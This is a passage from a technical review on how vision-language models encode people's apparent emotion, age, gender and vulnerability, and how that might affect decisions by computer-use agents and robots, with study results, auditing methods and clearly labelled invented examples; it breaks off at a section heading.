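The story vectors worked almost as well as the image vectors, despite the low similarity between them. An auditor could therefore get a usable emotion direction without collecting photos of faces. An angry message on the support agent's page and an angry face beside it might also have similar effects inside the model, though the study didn't test them together.

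Steering alone doesn't show that a model normally relies on a direction, so the team also tested removing the directions. Erasing everything along the six AffectNet vectors from Qwen3-VL's visual tokens lowered its accuracy from 98.6% to 78.1%, while erasing random directions left it at 99.0%. The starting accuracy was high because the team had selected photos that the model classified correctly. The model was using these directions to answer the question, but it also had information about emotion elsewhere.

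Emotion directions can carry over to other models. Ministral-3's emotion vectors had almost no effect in Qwen3-VL until the researchers rotated them to fit, using both models' vectors for 3,000 general photos. Adding a rotated vector made its emotion about 28 times more likely. InternVL3.5's language model is based on Qwen3, so agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than three independent replications would be.

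### From looking angry to seeming dangerous

Xing and colleagues also checked whether steering Qwen3-VL's emotion vectors affected its other judgements. The first two numeric columns show how often its answers changed on RAF-DB photos. The last two show the change in log p(safe) − log p(dangerous) when the model had to choose between those words, so a negative number means a shift towards "dangerous".

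| Added emotion | Emotion answers changed | Gender answers changed | Safe or dangerous, RAF-DB | Safe or dangerous, AffectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 79% | 2% | −2.60 | −1.42 |
| Fear | 54% | 0% | −1.98 | −1.13 |
| Sadness | 62% | 0% | +0.52 | −0.30 |
| Disgust | 13% | 3% | +0.18 | −0.31 |
| Surprise | 38% | 1% | +0.83 | +0.51 |
| Happiness | 38% | 4% | +0.77 | +0.59 |

On average, steering changed the emotion answer for 47% of images and the gender answer for 2%, so it didn't simply scramble what the model represented about the person. But gender is only one comparison, and the model's confidence in its gender answers may have been so high that steering could lower it without changing the answers.

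The safety result is more important for agents, because the question didn't mention emotion. The team reported no results with random vectors for this test, but general disruption wouldn't explain why anger and happiness had opposite effects. Agents often make similar judgements before they act. The support agent may need to decide whether a refund request is suspicious, and the home robot may need to decide whether it is safe to keep moving. Apparent anger could affect such a decision without the word "angry" appearing in the chain of thought.

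A model's judgement of a person may change without changing its action. Suppose the model starts with a 90% probability that a person is safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. The AffectNet shift for anger divides the odds by e^1.42, or about 4.1, which lowers the probability to 69%, so the output is still "safe". The RAF-DB shift divides the odds by about 13.5, which lowers the probability to 40%, so the output becomes "dangerous". Even then, the support agent might approve the refund because the order history and the company's rules clearly allow it.

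The test also differs from an agent's work. The researchers asked about safety directly, whereas an agent might never assess it. They added the vector to every visual token of a photo of a face, while the customer's photo covers about nine tokens in a thousand. A robot's action head doesn't choose between the words "safe" and "dangerous". An auditor would still have to measure the agent's clicks or the robot's movements directly.

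Steering had the largest effect when the question was about the person in the photo, but it also made the model more likely to attribute the added emotion to the assistant and to someone who wasn't in the picture. On a page about several people, one angry face might influence how the agent assesses the others.

### How much of this is in the encoder

All of these vectors came from the language model's layers, which process the encoder's output. The models received the photos only through their encoders, so the encoders' output must contain enough information to tell many of the expressions apart. That information may be only the shapes of mouths and eyebrows, which the language model then links to emotions.

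Two of the study's results are consistent with the language model doing some of this processing. At layer 18, the image vectors made many words for visual content more likely, while at layer 24 the words were more closely related to emotion. The relationships among the six AffectNet vectors also changed between ranges of layers, but those among one set of story vectors stayed nearly the same throughout.

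The emotion neurons in early CLIP models are more direct evidence that an encoder can link different signs of the same emotion by itself, but it is uncertain whether the retrained SigLIP 2 encoder in Qwen3-VL does the same. An auditor could train probes to detect apparent emotion from the encoder's output and from successive layers of the language model, then compare their accuracy. If the encoder probe did about as well as the later ones, apparent emotion would already be decodable before the language model.

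### Changing the face dataset changes the vectors

The source of the examples made more difference than the choice of model. Xing and colleagues ranked the 15 possible pairs of emotions by how far apart their vectors were and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.95 between models using the same source, but 0.66 between sources in the same model. RAF-DB was the main outlier, with a median correlation of 0.04 with the other sources.

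The results from the two datasets differed most for disgust and fear. With AffectNet, disgust was close to anger and fear was close to surprise. With RAF-DB, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger. Of the 50 RAF-DB photos most similar to Qwen3-VL's disgust vector from that dataset, only 8% were labeled "disgust", while 46% were labeled "happiness" and 44% "neutral". An auditor who used this vector to find disgusted-looking customers would mostly get smiling and neutral faces.

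The disgust vector still picked out 60% of the disgust photos when the team compared its score with those of the other five vectors. But vectors from RAF-DB classified only 38–42% of AffectNet photos correctly, against 17% by chance. An auditor should therefore build emotion probes from more than one face dataset.

### How well models recognise expressions

*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 11,072 face photos from four datasets. The models chose from a list of emotions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, matching the dataset's label for 61.55% of the photos. The best scores on each dataset were 78.68% on RAF-DB and 72.29% on FERPlus, but only 50.53% on AffectNet and 48.03% on SFEW 2.0. Newer models may score higher, but the highest achievable score is probably below 100% because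 annotators disagree about many faces.

Zhang and colleagues also give a score for each emotion, and these varied widely. The averages show that they are F1 scores, which penalise both missed faces and false alarms. The best model scored 86 for happiness, 64 for sadness, 43 for fear and 20 for contempt. An agent built on one of these models would probably recognise a smile but could easily mistake fear for something else.

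GPT-4o and GPT-5 matched the label for only about 23% of the photos. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to blurry images, which both models tended to label "neutral". Poor vision probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4o scored 1.4 for happiness on photos where a much smaller open model scored 84. If training made GPT-4o reluctant to name emotions, much as it refuses to name people, an auditor couldn't rely on its "neutral" answers to rule out an effect of the customer's expression.

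## What encoders represent about age, gender and vulnerability

Unlike emotion labels, age labels can in principle be checked against a fact, the person's date of birth. But a photo shows only how old someone looks, and gender labels based on photos have a similar limit. Vulnerability is even harder to judge from a photo, because it depends on the situation as well as the person.

### Reading age and gender with simple probes

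In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether a single direction in an encoder's vectors orders faces by age. They froze seven encoders and fitted a linear regression to each one's vectors, which is a linear probe that outputs an age instead of a probability. With a large CLIP encoder, the predictions for new photos from UTKFace, a standard set of faces with exact ages, were off by 4.25 years on average. A small neural network on the same vectors was off by 4.10 years, so the linear probe could read nearly all the age information that the network could. MiVOLO, a model built to estimate age, was off by 4.23 years.

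The UTKFace test covered only people aged 21 to 60. If ages were spread evenly over that range, always guessing the middle would give an average error of about ten years. The team also used Adience, which sorts people of all ages into eight groups. The table shows how well the predicted order matched the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| Encoder | UTKFace, ages 21–60 | Adience, all ages | Adience, same network untrained |
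|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt-L | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| DINOv2 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50 (no text training) | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

DINOv2 learned to represent apparent age without captions, so an encoder can learn this from images alone. Subtracting the vector of one very young person from that of one very old person was enough to produce an age direction that scored about 0.75 on Adience.

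However, the age direction depends on the dataset it is learned from. One learned from UTKFace scored only 0.55 on Adience, while one learned from Adience scored 0.91. The UTKFace direction also overlapped with a direction for picture quality (cosine similarity 0.22), so a probe may partly measure picture quality.

In *Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model*, Taka, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression on CLIP's vectors for faces from the FairFace dataset. The trained classifier matched the gender label for 96.16% of new faces and the age label, one of nine groups, for 60.13%. When they used text prompts instead, CLIP scored 95.06% for gender but only 39.84% for age. An auditor who takes an age direction from CLIP's text encoder could therefore badly underestimate how much information about age the image vectors contain.

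Text prompts can also give misleading results for gender. In *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation*, Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP images of only the area around the eyes. It labelled 98.8% of men correctly but only 54.9% of women. Moving the cut-off between "male" and "female" raised overall accuracy from 75.6% to 85.3%, which shows that the vectors contained much of the information and the default cut-off was in the wrong place.

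Whole faces still gave good results after the team halved the resolution. But CLIP enlarges every picture to a fixed size before processing it, so a small face still fills the whole input. The support agent gets only about nine visual tokens for the customer's photo, so its accuracy could be much lower.

### Comparing years with age groups

An error of 4.25 years and an accuracy of 60% can't be compared directly, because the error measures how far guesses are from the true age and the accuracy measures how often they fall in the right ten-year group. A guess of 31 for a 29-year-old is only two years out but is in the wrong group. If the probe guesses 28 for a 21-year-old, the group is right even though the guess is seven years out.

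A rough calculation shows that the two results are compatible. It can't show more than that because the datasets and encoders differ. If ages are spread evenly within a ten-year group, an error of e years (up to ten) puts the guess in the wrong group with probability e/10. An average error of 4.25 years would then put at least 57.5% of people in the right group, which is close to the FairFace result.

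Neither figure measures how well an encoder separates children from adults. The UTKFace test left out everyone under 21, and one of FairFace's groups runs from 10 to 19. A probe that always predicted the right FairFace group could still fail to tell a 12-year-old child from a 19-year-old adult. Adience has finer groups for young people, but the order score doesn't give the error rate at any particular age. The home robot's auditor needs photos of people whose exact ages are known, on both sides of whichever age boundary matters.

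The labels also limit what a probe can measure. Taka and colleagues describe FairFace's labels as perceived age and gender, so they have the same limit as emotion labels. FairFace has only two gender labels, so a probe trained on them must put everyone in one of two groups. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, from the disability-rights organisation DREDF, notes concerns about the accuracy and ethics of systems that classify people this way, particularly for transgender and gender-nonconforming people.

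### Lipstick and drawn-on stubble

Small changes to a face can shift age estimates by years. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, used software to draw stubble, lipstick, eye makeup or a moustache on photos of children. They then checked whether seven models estimated each child's age as 13 or over. Their main measure was

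flip rate = children judged under 13 before the edit but not after / children judged under 13 before the edit

These are the results in per cent for five of the models on UTKFace photos of children aged 6 to 12:

| Model | Judged under 13 before editing | Flipped by stubble | Flipped by lipstick | Flipped by eye makeup | Flipped by moustache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO | 80.4 | 61.0 | 13.2 | 22.4 | 0.6 |
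| ViT-Age | 84.9 | 37.3 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| SigLIP 2, fine-tuned for age | 70.7 | 21.0 | 39.5 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 96.2 | 16.5 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 98.0 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Lipstick raised the SigLIP 2 model's age estimates by 8.6 years on average. This model was already wrong about 29% of the unedited children, so its errors may come from the fine-tuning as much as from the encoder. Across all models and datasets, eye makeup lowered the average estimated age by only 0.2 years but flipped the classification of 4.8% of the children. The edits were crude overlays, and no child wore real makeup for the test. More realistic beards, made with an image generator, raised the average flip rate for beards from 20.8% to 36.3%.

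The researchers then trained small classifiers on the models' frozen vectors, adding a few edited photos to the training set. When the edited photos equalled only 1% of the photos of children, a training method that gives more weight to unusual examples raised accuracy on the worst type of edit from 59.2% to 93.0% for MiVOLO's vectors. The vectors therefore contained information that separates a child wearing makeup from an older person, but the ordinary classifier hadn't learned to use it. The training and test photos had the same four kinds of edit, so the classifier might still fail on a new kind of disguise.

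### What vulnerability means

For an audit, a person is vulnerable in a given situation if an action that is safe for most adults is more likely to harm them, or if they are less able to avoid or recover from the harm. A wheelchair user may be less able to move away from the home robot's arm but is no more vulnerable than anyone else to a delayed refund. Driving researchers use the word more broadly. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems, counts pedestrians and cyclists in general among "vulnerable road users".

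No standard face dataset labels vulnerability, so an auditor has to break it into signs that an image can show:

| Sign | What an image may show | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | Face, body size, proportions | Exact age, whether a carer is nearby |
| Frailty | Posture, thinness, unsteady stance | Strength, balance, risk of fracture |
| Wheelchair or cane | The aid itself | What the person can do with it or without it |
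| Pregnancy | Body shape | Early pregnancy |
| Injury | Bandage, cast, blood | Pain, internal injury |
| Distress | Expression, posture | What the person feels, and why |
| Sleep | Closed eyes, lying down | Whether the person is asleep, resting or unconscious |

A profile photo is unlikely to show that a customer is in debt, recently bereaved, living with dementia or under pressure from someone else in the room. The support agent may learn some of this from a message on the account page, which is also part of the screenshot.

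Signs of vulnerability look very different from one another, so each needs its own probe. An encoder that distinguishes wheelchair users from other people may not distinguish a sleeping person from one who has collapsed. Early CLIP models had a neuron linked to pregnancy, but that doesn't show whether a current encoder represents frailty or injury. Driving research includes some measurements for children and mobility aids.

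### Children and mobility aids in driving research

A system has to detect a person before it can recognise that the person is a child. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 of the best-performing detectors missed children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight later detectors and found a miss rate 20.14% higher for children. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

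Children tend to take up less of the picture, and detectors do worse on small figures. The 2019 study also suggests that children are rare in the training photos and move in more varied ways. These detectors are older than current agents and do a different job from a general encoder. Carmakers don't publish their own detectors. In King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, Jie Zhang, who worked on the later study, infers that those detectors share the problem because carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems. Tests of the home robot should therefore include children who are far away or partly hidden as well as clear photos of faces.

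Detectors find people in wheelchairs much more easily than people with canes. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) tested seven detectors on videos of students using mobility aids in a car park, filmed from a four-metre pole. On a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding people and locating them precisely, the best detector reached 72.2 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs but only 14.0 for people with canes. The detectors often mistook cane users for pedestrians without an aid, probably because canes are thin. The students didn't need the aids, so the videos can't show whether a detector would recognise an unsteady walk.

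A more direct test of an encoder comes from Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*. They trained a linear probe on frozen SigLIP 2 vectors to tell manual wheelchairs from powered ones. It was right for 75.6% of 194 test photos. But 147 of those photos showed manual wheelchairs, so always answering "manual" would have scored 75.8%. A fairer measure averages the accuracy for each type:

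balanced accuracy = (80.3% + 61.0%) / 2 ≈ 70.6%

Always answering "manual" would score 50% on this measure, so the probe had learned something. A small image classifier that the team trained end to end reached 89.2%. The encoder may drop details such as a joystick, or it may keep them in a form that a linear probe can't read. The test didn't measure whether SigLIP 2 separates wheelchair users from everyone else, which is a simpler distinction.

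Models can fail on people who move in unusual ways, and benchmarks can miss these failures. DREDF reports that when a researcher tested a driving model on images of a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, the model didn't recognise her as a person and indicated that the car should drive on. This is a single anecdote, but auditors can easily test similar cases.

A person's mobility aid, even when correctly recognised, is weak evidence of what they can do. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) analyses answers from 135 people about whether they could get past obstacles on a pavement. For each obstacle, it compares the answers of people who use the same type of aid. At least 80% of them gave the same answer in only 36 of 260 comparisons.

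### A probe that has learned the wrong thing

Suppose the home robot's auditor wants a probe for people who need extra space and collects photos of children and wheelchair users. The children are all short. The wheelchair photos come from a source like the one *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes, which has over 17,000 images from indoor settings such as hospitals. The comparison photos show adults standing in homes and offices.

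The probe scores 94% on new photos from the same sources. The auditor then runs it on 100 photos of each kind below, with these invented results:

| Test image | Should the probe flag it? | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tall adult standing in a kitchen | No | 6 |
| Young child in a kitchen | Yes | 90 |
| Adult of short stature in a kitchen | No | 84 |
| Tall 12-year-old in a kitchen | Yes | 31 |
| Adult on a kitchen chair | No | 35 |
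| Wheelchair user in a kitchen | Yes | 38 |
| Wheelchair user in a hospital corridor | Yes | 93 |
| Doctor standing in a hospital corridor | No | 81 |
| Empty hospital corridor | No | 77 |

The probe flags adults of short stature almost as often as young children and misses most of the tall 12-year-olds, so it mainly detects height. It flags wheelchair users in a kitchen hardly more often than adults on ordinary chairs, so the wheelchair itself has almost no effect. It also flags an empty hospital corridor, so the hospital background alone is enough to trigger it.

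To train a better probe, the auditor needs photos in which adults and children overlap in height and people with and without wheelchairs appear in the same rooms. The auditor should then repeat the same tests on the new probe, using photos of rooms it wasn't trained on.

### Whether an agent should know

The case for representing vulnerability is that some people need different treatment to be equally safe. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) simulates a self-driving car that uses Qwen3-VL to describe pedestrians and a second model to classify them as children, adults or seniors. The car multiplies its braking distances by 1.4 for children and 1.2 for seniors. Compared with using the adult distances for everyone, this cut near-collisions from 10 to 4 in 60 scenarios with children, and from 11 to 5 in 60 with seniors.

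However, Pu and colleagues didn't test a car that used the longer distances for everyone. Their experiment shows that braking earlier prevents near-collisions, but not that the car needs to identify children. Extra caution around everyone would also protect a child whom the system mistook for an adult, perhaps because she was wearing lipstick. But it would slow traffic, or make a home robot take longer over every task. Whether age information is worth having depends on how large these delays are and how often the system gets age wrong.

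The argument against representing these traits is that the same information makes it easier to exploit or exclude people. A company could have its support agent push expensive add-ons on customers who look old, and the two-photo method would let it find them without a labelled dataset. A robot might refuse to hand a hot drink to a capable adult because she uses a wheelchair. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) found that when a prompt mentioned a disability, 15 models speculated more about the person in the photo and described them more in terms of what they lacked. The models learned about the disability from the prompt, so the study doesn't show that seeing a wheelchair has the same effect.

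Removing this information from the encoder would prevent some of these harms, but a robot may need it to protect a child. A developer can instead restrict what the agent does with it. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a car's prediction about a wheelchair should bring up a boarding checklist or prompt a person to confirm, rather than directly control the ramp or restraints. The passenger can then correct a wrong prediction. This works less well for a small child or someone who is asleep, because they can't tell the robot what they need.

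## How a person's appearance can change what a computer-use agent does

A computer-use agent rarely has to describe a person, but it often has to choose between people or decide what to do about one:

| Where the person appears | What the agent may have to decide |
|---|---|
| Profile photo beside a message or account | Whom to answer first, whether to approve a refund |
| Job application with a photo | Whom to shortlist, what salary to propose |
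| Listing for a room, ride or service | Whom to book, what price to offer |
| Video call | Whom to admit, whose request to pass on |
| Identity document | Whether to accept it or flag it for a person to check |

A person's appearance should not affect most of these choices. Checking identity documents is an exception, because the agent may have to compare the photo with a selfie. Most of the evidence on such choices comes from vision-language models answering questions about photos.

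### Pixels or page code

Many agents get a page as both a screenshot, which goes through the visual encoder, and text from the page's code. This text could be the document object model (the browser's record of everything on the page) or the accessibility tree (the description that screen readers use), and it may include the customer's date of birth or a caption such as "elderly woman smiling". If the support agent treats older customers differently because of a date of birth in this text, erasing apparent age from the visual tokens won't change its behaviour.

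Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, built 735 tests to find out which source models rely on. In the main type, they left the screenshot alone and changed one piece of text in the code, so that a button might read "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the code. The model then had to report what the screen showed. If C is the set of tests that a model answers correctly from the screenshot alone, their main measure is

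gap = tests in C where the model gives the code's answer once it has both / all tests in C

A gap of 0.5 means that the code overrode half of what the model could read correctly from the pixels. The table gives the results in per cent:

| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Gap for edited text | Followed outdated code on live pages | Followed the screen for icons and switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
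| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 30 | 38 | 96 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85 | 71 | 76 | 98 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89 | 75 | 88 | 80 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92 | 45 | 45 | 40 |

The live pages needed no editing because a clock or price had changed between when the crawler saved the code and when it took the screenshot. Two people given the same kind of conflicting information followed the code only 3% of the time.

The last column is the most relevant to photos. For on-screen items that aren't text, the three general models mostly relied on the pixels. OS-Atlas, whose developers trained it to act on lists of page elements, mostly relied on the code. A face isn't text either, so a general model may well rely on the pixels for information about a customer, unless the code states the customer's age or gender. This is an inference, because none of the 735 tests was about a person.

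In Qwen2.5-VL, Zhang and colleagues traced the effect to the altered words. When they blanked out those words inside the model, 63% of the answers that had matched the code switched back to matching the screen, compared with 3% when they blanked out random words from the code.

How often the model followed the false code also depended on how it specified its clicks. The researchers had the same model, Qwen2.5-VL, pick targets on phone screens in four ways. It followed the false code in 11% of tests when it gave screen coordinates, 64% with an element's ID, 90% with a number from a list and 98% with a text label. An agent that clicks on coordinates therefore depends more on its visual encoder to find the right button. Whether a face influences which button it chooses is a separate question.

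An early mistake can also persist. In short web tasks that needed at least two steps, models that followed false code at the first step failed 97–100% of the time, even though every later screen was accurate. If a customer's photo changed the support agent's first click, the agent might not correct the mistake on later pages.

### Testing with matched images

An auditor can test whether a customer's appearance changes what the agent does by making two versions of the customer's account page, each with a different photo from a matched pair. The code, the order history and the customer's message stay the same.

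In an invented example, an auditor makes 200 such pairs, each showing the same customer looking younger and older. The support agent approves 150 refunds with the younger photos and 138 with the older ones. It approves only the younger version in 16 pairs and only the older version in 4. If age made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time.

The auditor also needs to run the agent twice on identical pages, because its choice may vary at random. If the choice differs in 8 of 200 identical pairs, some of the 20 differences found when the photo changed are probably random too.

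Comparing more than two versions makes noise easier to misread. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, show that the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups is normally larger than the gap between two runs, even if the groups don't differ at all. For normally distributed noise,

expected range of six / expected range of two ≈ 2.53 / 1.13 ≈ 2.25

With ten versions of each photo, noise alone would give a ratio of about 2.7. This is higher than the ratio of about 2.4 that the team interpreted as substantial disparity in an earlier draft.

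When several people appear on one page, the auditor should also vary their positions. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that reordering the options changed an average of about 15% of choices across 13 models. A model that tends to pick the first applicant could seem to prefer whichever face the auditor put first.

### Changing only the face

The most careful matched-image study is *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026). They took eight real photos of people in each of six occupations and used an image editor to make ten versions of each photo, with a male and a female face for each of five racial groups (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). The clothes, pose, background and lighting were meant to stay the same across the versions, which totaled 480 pictures.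 Pixels changed about six times as much inside the face region as outside it.

In the first task, models compared two versions of the same photo and chose who seemed to earn more, who seemed better educated, or whom they would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Each model answered twice with the order swapped, and the team kept a pair only if the model chose the same face both times. They discarded 19% of pairs, mostly because a model refused. The table shows how often the favoured group won, in per cent, averaged over all pairs of groups and converted from the study's polarisation scores:

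| Model | Income | Education | Comfortable approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 92 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 89 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89 | 68 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88 | 75 | 79 |

Choosing at random would give about 56%, because each pair of groups had at most 48 photos. The models mostly chose male faces for income and female faces for approachability. White men often won the income comparisons, while Black women lost to nearly every other group.

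These numbers are high partly because the prompt asked the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. The results show that the models can link faces to stereotypes, but not that they would act on those stereotypes in ordinary work.

The second task gave the models a single portrait and asked them to choose a salary bracket and an education level. On average, the models assigned higher salary brackets to male versions of the portrait, and lower ones to most non-White groups than to White versions. The evidence for these differences is modest. When the researchers resampled the photos, the confidence interval for the gender gap excluded zero in only one of the eight combinations of model and question, and the interval for the race gap did so in four.

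The third task is the closest to an agent's work. The models played a hiring manager and recommended a salary from an occupation, a short biography and a portrait. The prompt didn't mention stereotypes or ask about appearance. The team combined 50 biographies with 80 portraits in each occupation, for 24,000 cases per model, and tested whether recommendations differed systematically by race or gender:

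| Model | Occupations with a significant race effect | Race, all occupations together | Occupations with a significant gender effect | Gender, all occupations together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 6 of 6 | p < 0.001 | 1 of 6 | p = 0.133 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | p = 0.470 | 2 of 6 | p = 0.082 |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 6 | p = 0.055 | 0 of 6 | p = 0.349 |

The Llama results are good evidence that a face alone can change a decision. The race effect was significant in every occupation, and the biographies were the same for every face, so the difference must have come from the image. The evidence for GPT-5 is weak, because a single significant result (p = 0.039) among six tests could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can favour a group in one occupation and penalise it in another, so the combined result across occupations can hide real effects. This may explain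 the results for Gemini. The largest racial gaps were in recommendations for chief executives.

It is less clear from the study which trait the models responded to. About 12% of the edited faces had a different expression from most versions of the same photo, though excluding them hardly changed the results about approachability. The editing could also change people's hair, and it may have changed how attractive they looked. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) found that attractiveness influenced the decisions of seven models across 91 scenarios, and that its effect varied with gender, age and race.

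The choice of image editor may also matter. The researchers repeated the multiple-choice task with a second editor on 12 of the photos. For each model and question, they checked whether the gender gap and the race gap had the same direction with both editors. In five of the twelve comparisons, the directions agreed half the time, no better than chance. The test was small, but it suggests that an auditor should use at least two editors.

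Tests with matched images have also found preferences outside hiring. *The Face of Persuasion* (2025) edited the race and gender of the main person in adverts and asked models which version was more persuasive. The vision-language models consistently favoured images of White people. An agent that picks images for a shop or a campaign could make this kind of choice many times a day.

### Judging what a face can't show

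An agent can also treat every group alike and still draw conclusions that a photo can't support. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) asked eight models 69 questions about hiring, legal matters and healthcare for each of 1,505 real faces. Some questions stated the relevant facts, such as that a candidate was qualified. Others asked whether the person looked suspicious or needed urgent care, and for these the right answer was "cannot tell".

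Ovis2.5 answered 93.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while Llama 3.2 11B answered 21.9% correctly. On questions about roles and traits that a face can't reveal, Llama gave a definite answer 99% of the time, with a gap of only 0.7 percentage points between groups. An audit that only compared groups could pass this model, even though an agent built on it might flag customers from every group as suspicious.

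The rate of unfavourable answers mostly differed little between groups, by an average of 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points depending on the domain and trait. A small difference in percentage points can still be large in relative terms. In hiring, Qwen2.5-VL gave unfavourable answers for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women, so men received them more than four times as often.

The most striking ratio, nine to one, is much less reliable. InternVL3's healthcare answers were unfavourable 0.9% of the time for Black people and 0.1% of the time for Asian people. But there were only 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions with an unfavourable option, so 0.1% is about one answer. Khazaie and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The photos in each group also showed different people, so lighting, expression or clothing could explain some of the differences.

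### When the trait is in the text

Researchers have studied agents' decisions more extensively with traits described in words. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, November 2026) collects 506 everyday scenarios in which GPT-5.4 chose differently depending on race, gender identity or political ideology. The model faced each choice 20 times per group, playing a different invented person each time. In one scenario, 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, compared with all of the characters in the other ideological groups.

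The atlas is useful for comparison, but it contains no evidence about visual encoders because all its characters were described in text. The model also played these characters itself, whereas the support agent decides what to do about someone else. The number 506 doesn't show how common such bias is, because Alexander and colleagues were searching for differences. They rewrote scenarios up to three times if no clear difference appeared, and kept only those with a significant result.

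When the team reran 306 of the scenarios with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices followed the same general order in more than 92% of cases. This suggests that current language models share many associations between groups and behaviour. A photo could trigger the same associations if the encoder represents the trait and the language model links it to the group, but the atlas includes no test of this.

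Morla and colleagues tested something closer to the support agent's situation. They asked models to make decisions about other people, whose race and gender were suggested only by their names. Across 7,909 decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, they found a consistent effect only in hiring, and it was small (0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the noise between repeated calls). Names associated with White men got the lowest scores, the opposite of what we would expect from Llama's income choices from faces. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will respond to a photo as it does to a name.

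### The untested step between a face and a click

No published study seems to have varied a person's face inside a live computer-use task. Morla and colleagues note that well-known agent benchmarks such as WebArena and Mind2Web don't vary the traits of the people involved. The models in their own study only stated decisions and didn't carry them out. The benchmark by Li and colleagues includes tasks based on real websites, but it varies only the order of options, the labels or the accompanying text, not how a person looks.

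Some studies have tested parts of the situation. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) turn résumés into images with and without a profile photo, so the face appears on a page full of relevant text, but the model still returns only a score. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) found that edits to product photos and other pictures, such as changes to the lighting or background, significantly changed which option a model picked. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) ran a browser agent in a mock shop where the researchers controlled every listing. An auditor could adapt that shop by adding matched photos of the sellers and recording what the agent buys.

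There also seems to be no published work that probes the internal layers of a computer-use agent for information about people. The closest study, *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026), concerns instructions that the agent shouldn't follow, such as clicking "delete" to save a file. It compares an agent's internal vectors for possible and impossible instructions to find a direction that separates them. When a new instruction's vector lines up with that direction, the method adds a second vector that pushes the agent towards stopping.

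Qwen3-VL-8B correctly stopped 10% of the time when an instruction contradicted itself. A prompt telling it to check the instruction first raised this to 39%, and adding the vector as well raised it to 69%. Changing an agent's internal vectors can therefore change which action it chooses. But the vectors came from the language model's layers rather than its visual encoder, at the point where the agent starts to write its action, and the tests used recorded screenshots.

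No one has tested whether the information the encoder's vectors contain about a person changes the action an agent chooses on an ordinary page.

The customer's photo could have a smaller effect on this page than in the portrait studies, because it takes up little of the page and the order history gives the agent better reasons for its decision. The photo could matter most in borderline cases, where the order history doesn't settle the decision. To test this step, an auditor would have to replace only the visual tokens that encode the customer's photo, leave the page's code unchanged, and record whether the agent clicks a different button.

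## How a person's presence and appearance can change what a robot does

A customer's photo takes up very little of a screenshot, but a person standing near a robot can fill much of the camera frame, and a wrong movement can injure them. A robot should move differently when someone is close, and it may need to leave extra room for a small child, but it shouldn't leave someone less room because of their race. A robot can therefore make a mistake by ignoring information about a person that its vectors contain, or by acting on information that should make no difference.

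In this invented example, three robots put a cup on a table. The numbers give the smallest gap, in centimetres, between the arm and the spot beside the table where a person may be standing:

| Beside the table | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| White adult | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Black adult | 20 | 35 | 25 |
| White child | 20 | 50 | 50 |

Three robots with the same encoder could behave differently around people. Robot A ignores them. Robot B's arm leaves extra room for adults and even more for children. Robot C does the same, except that it leaves less room for a Black adult than for a White one. A probe might read age and race equally well in all three encoders, so an auditor has to measure the arm's path to tell the robots apart.

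### From the camera to the arm

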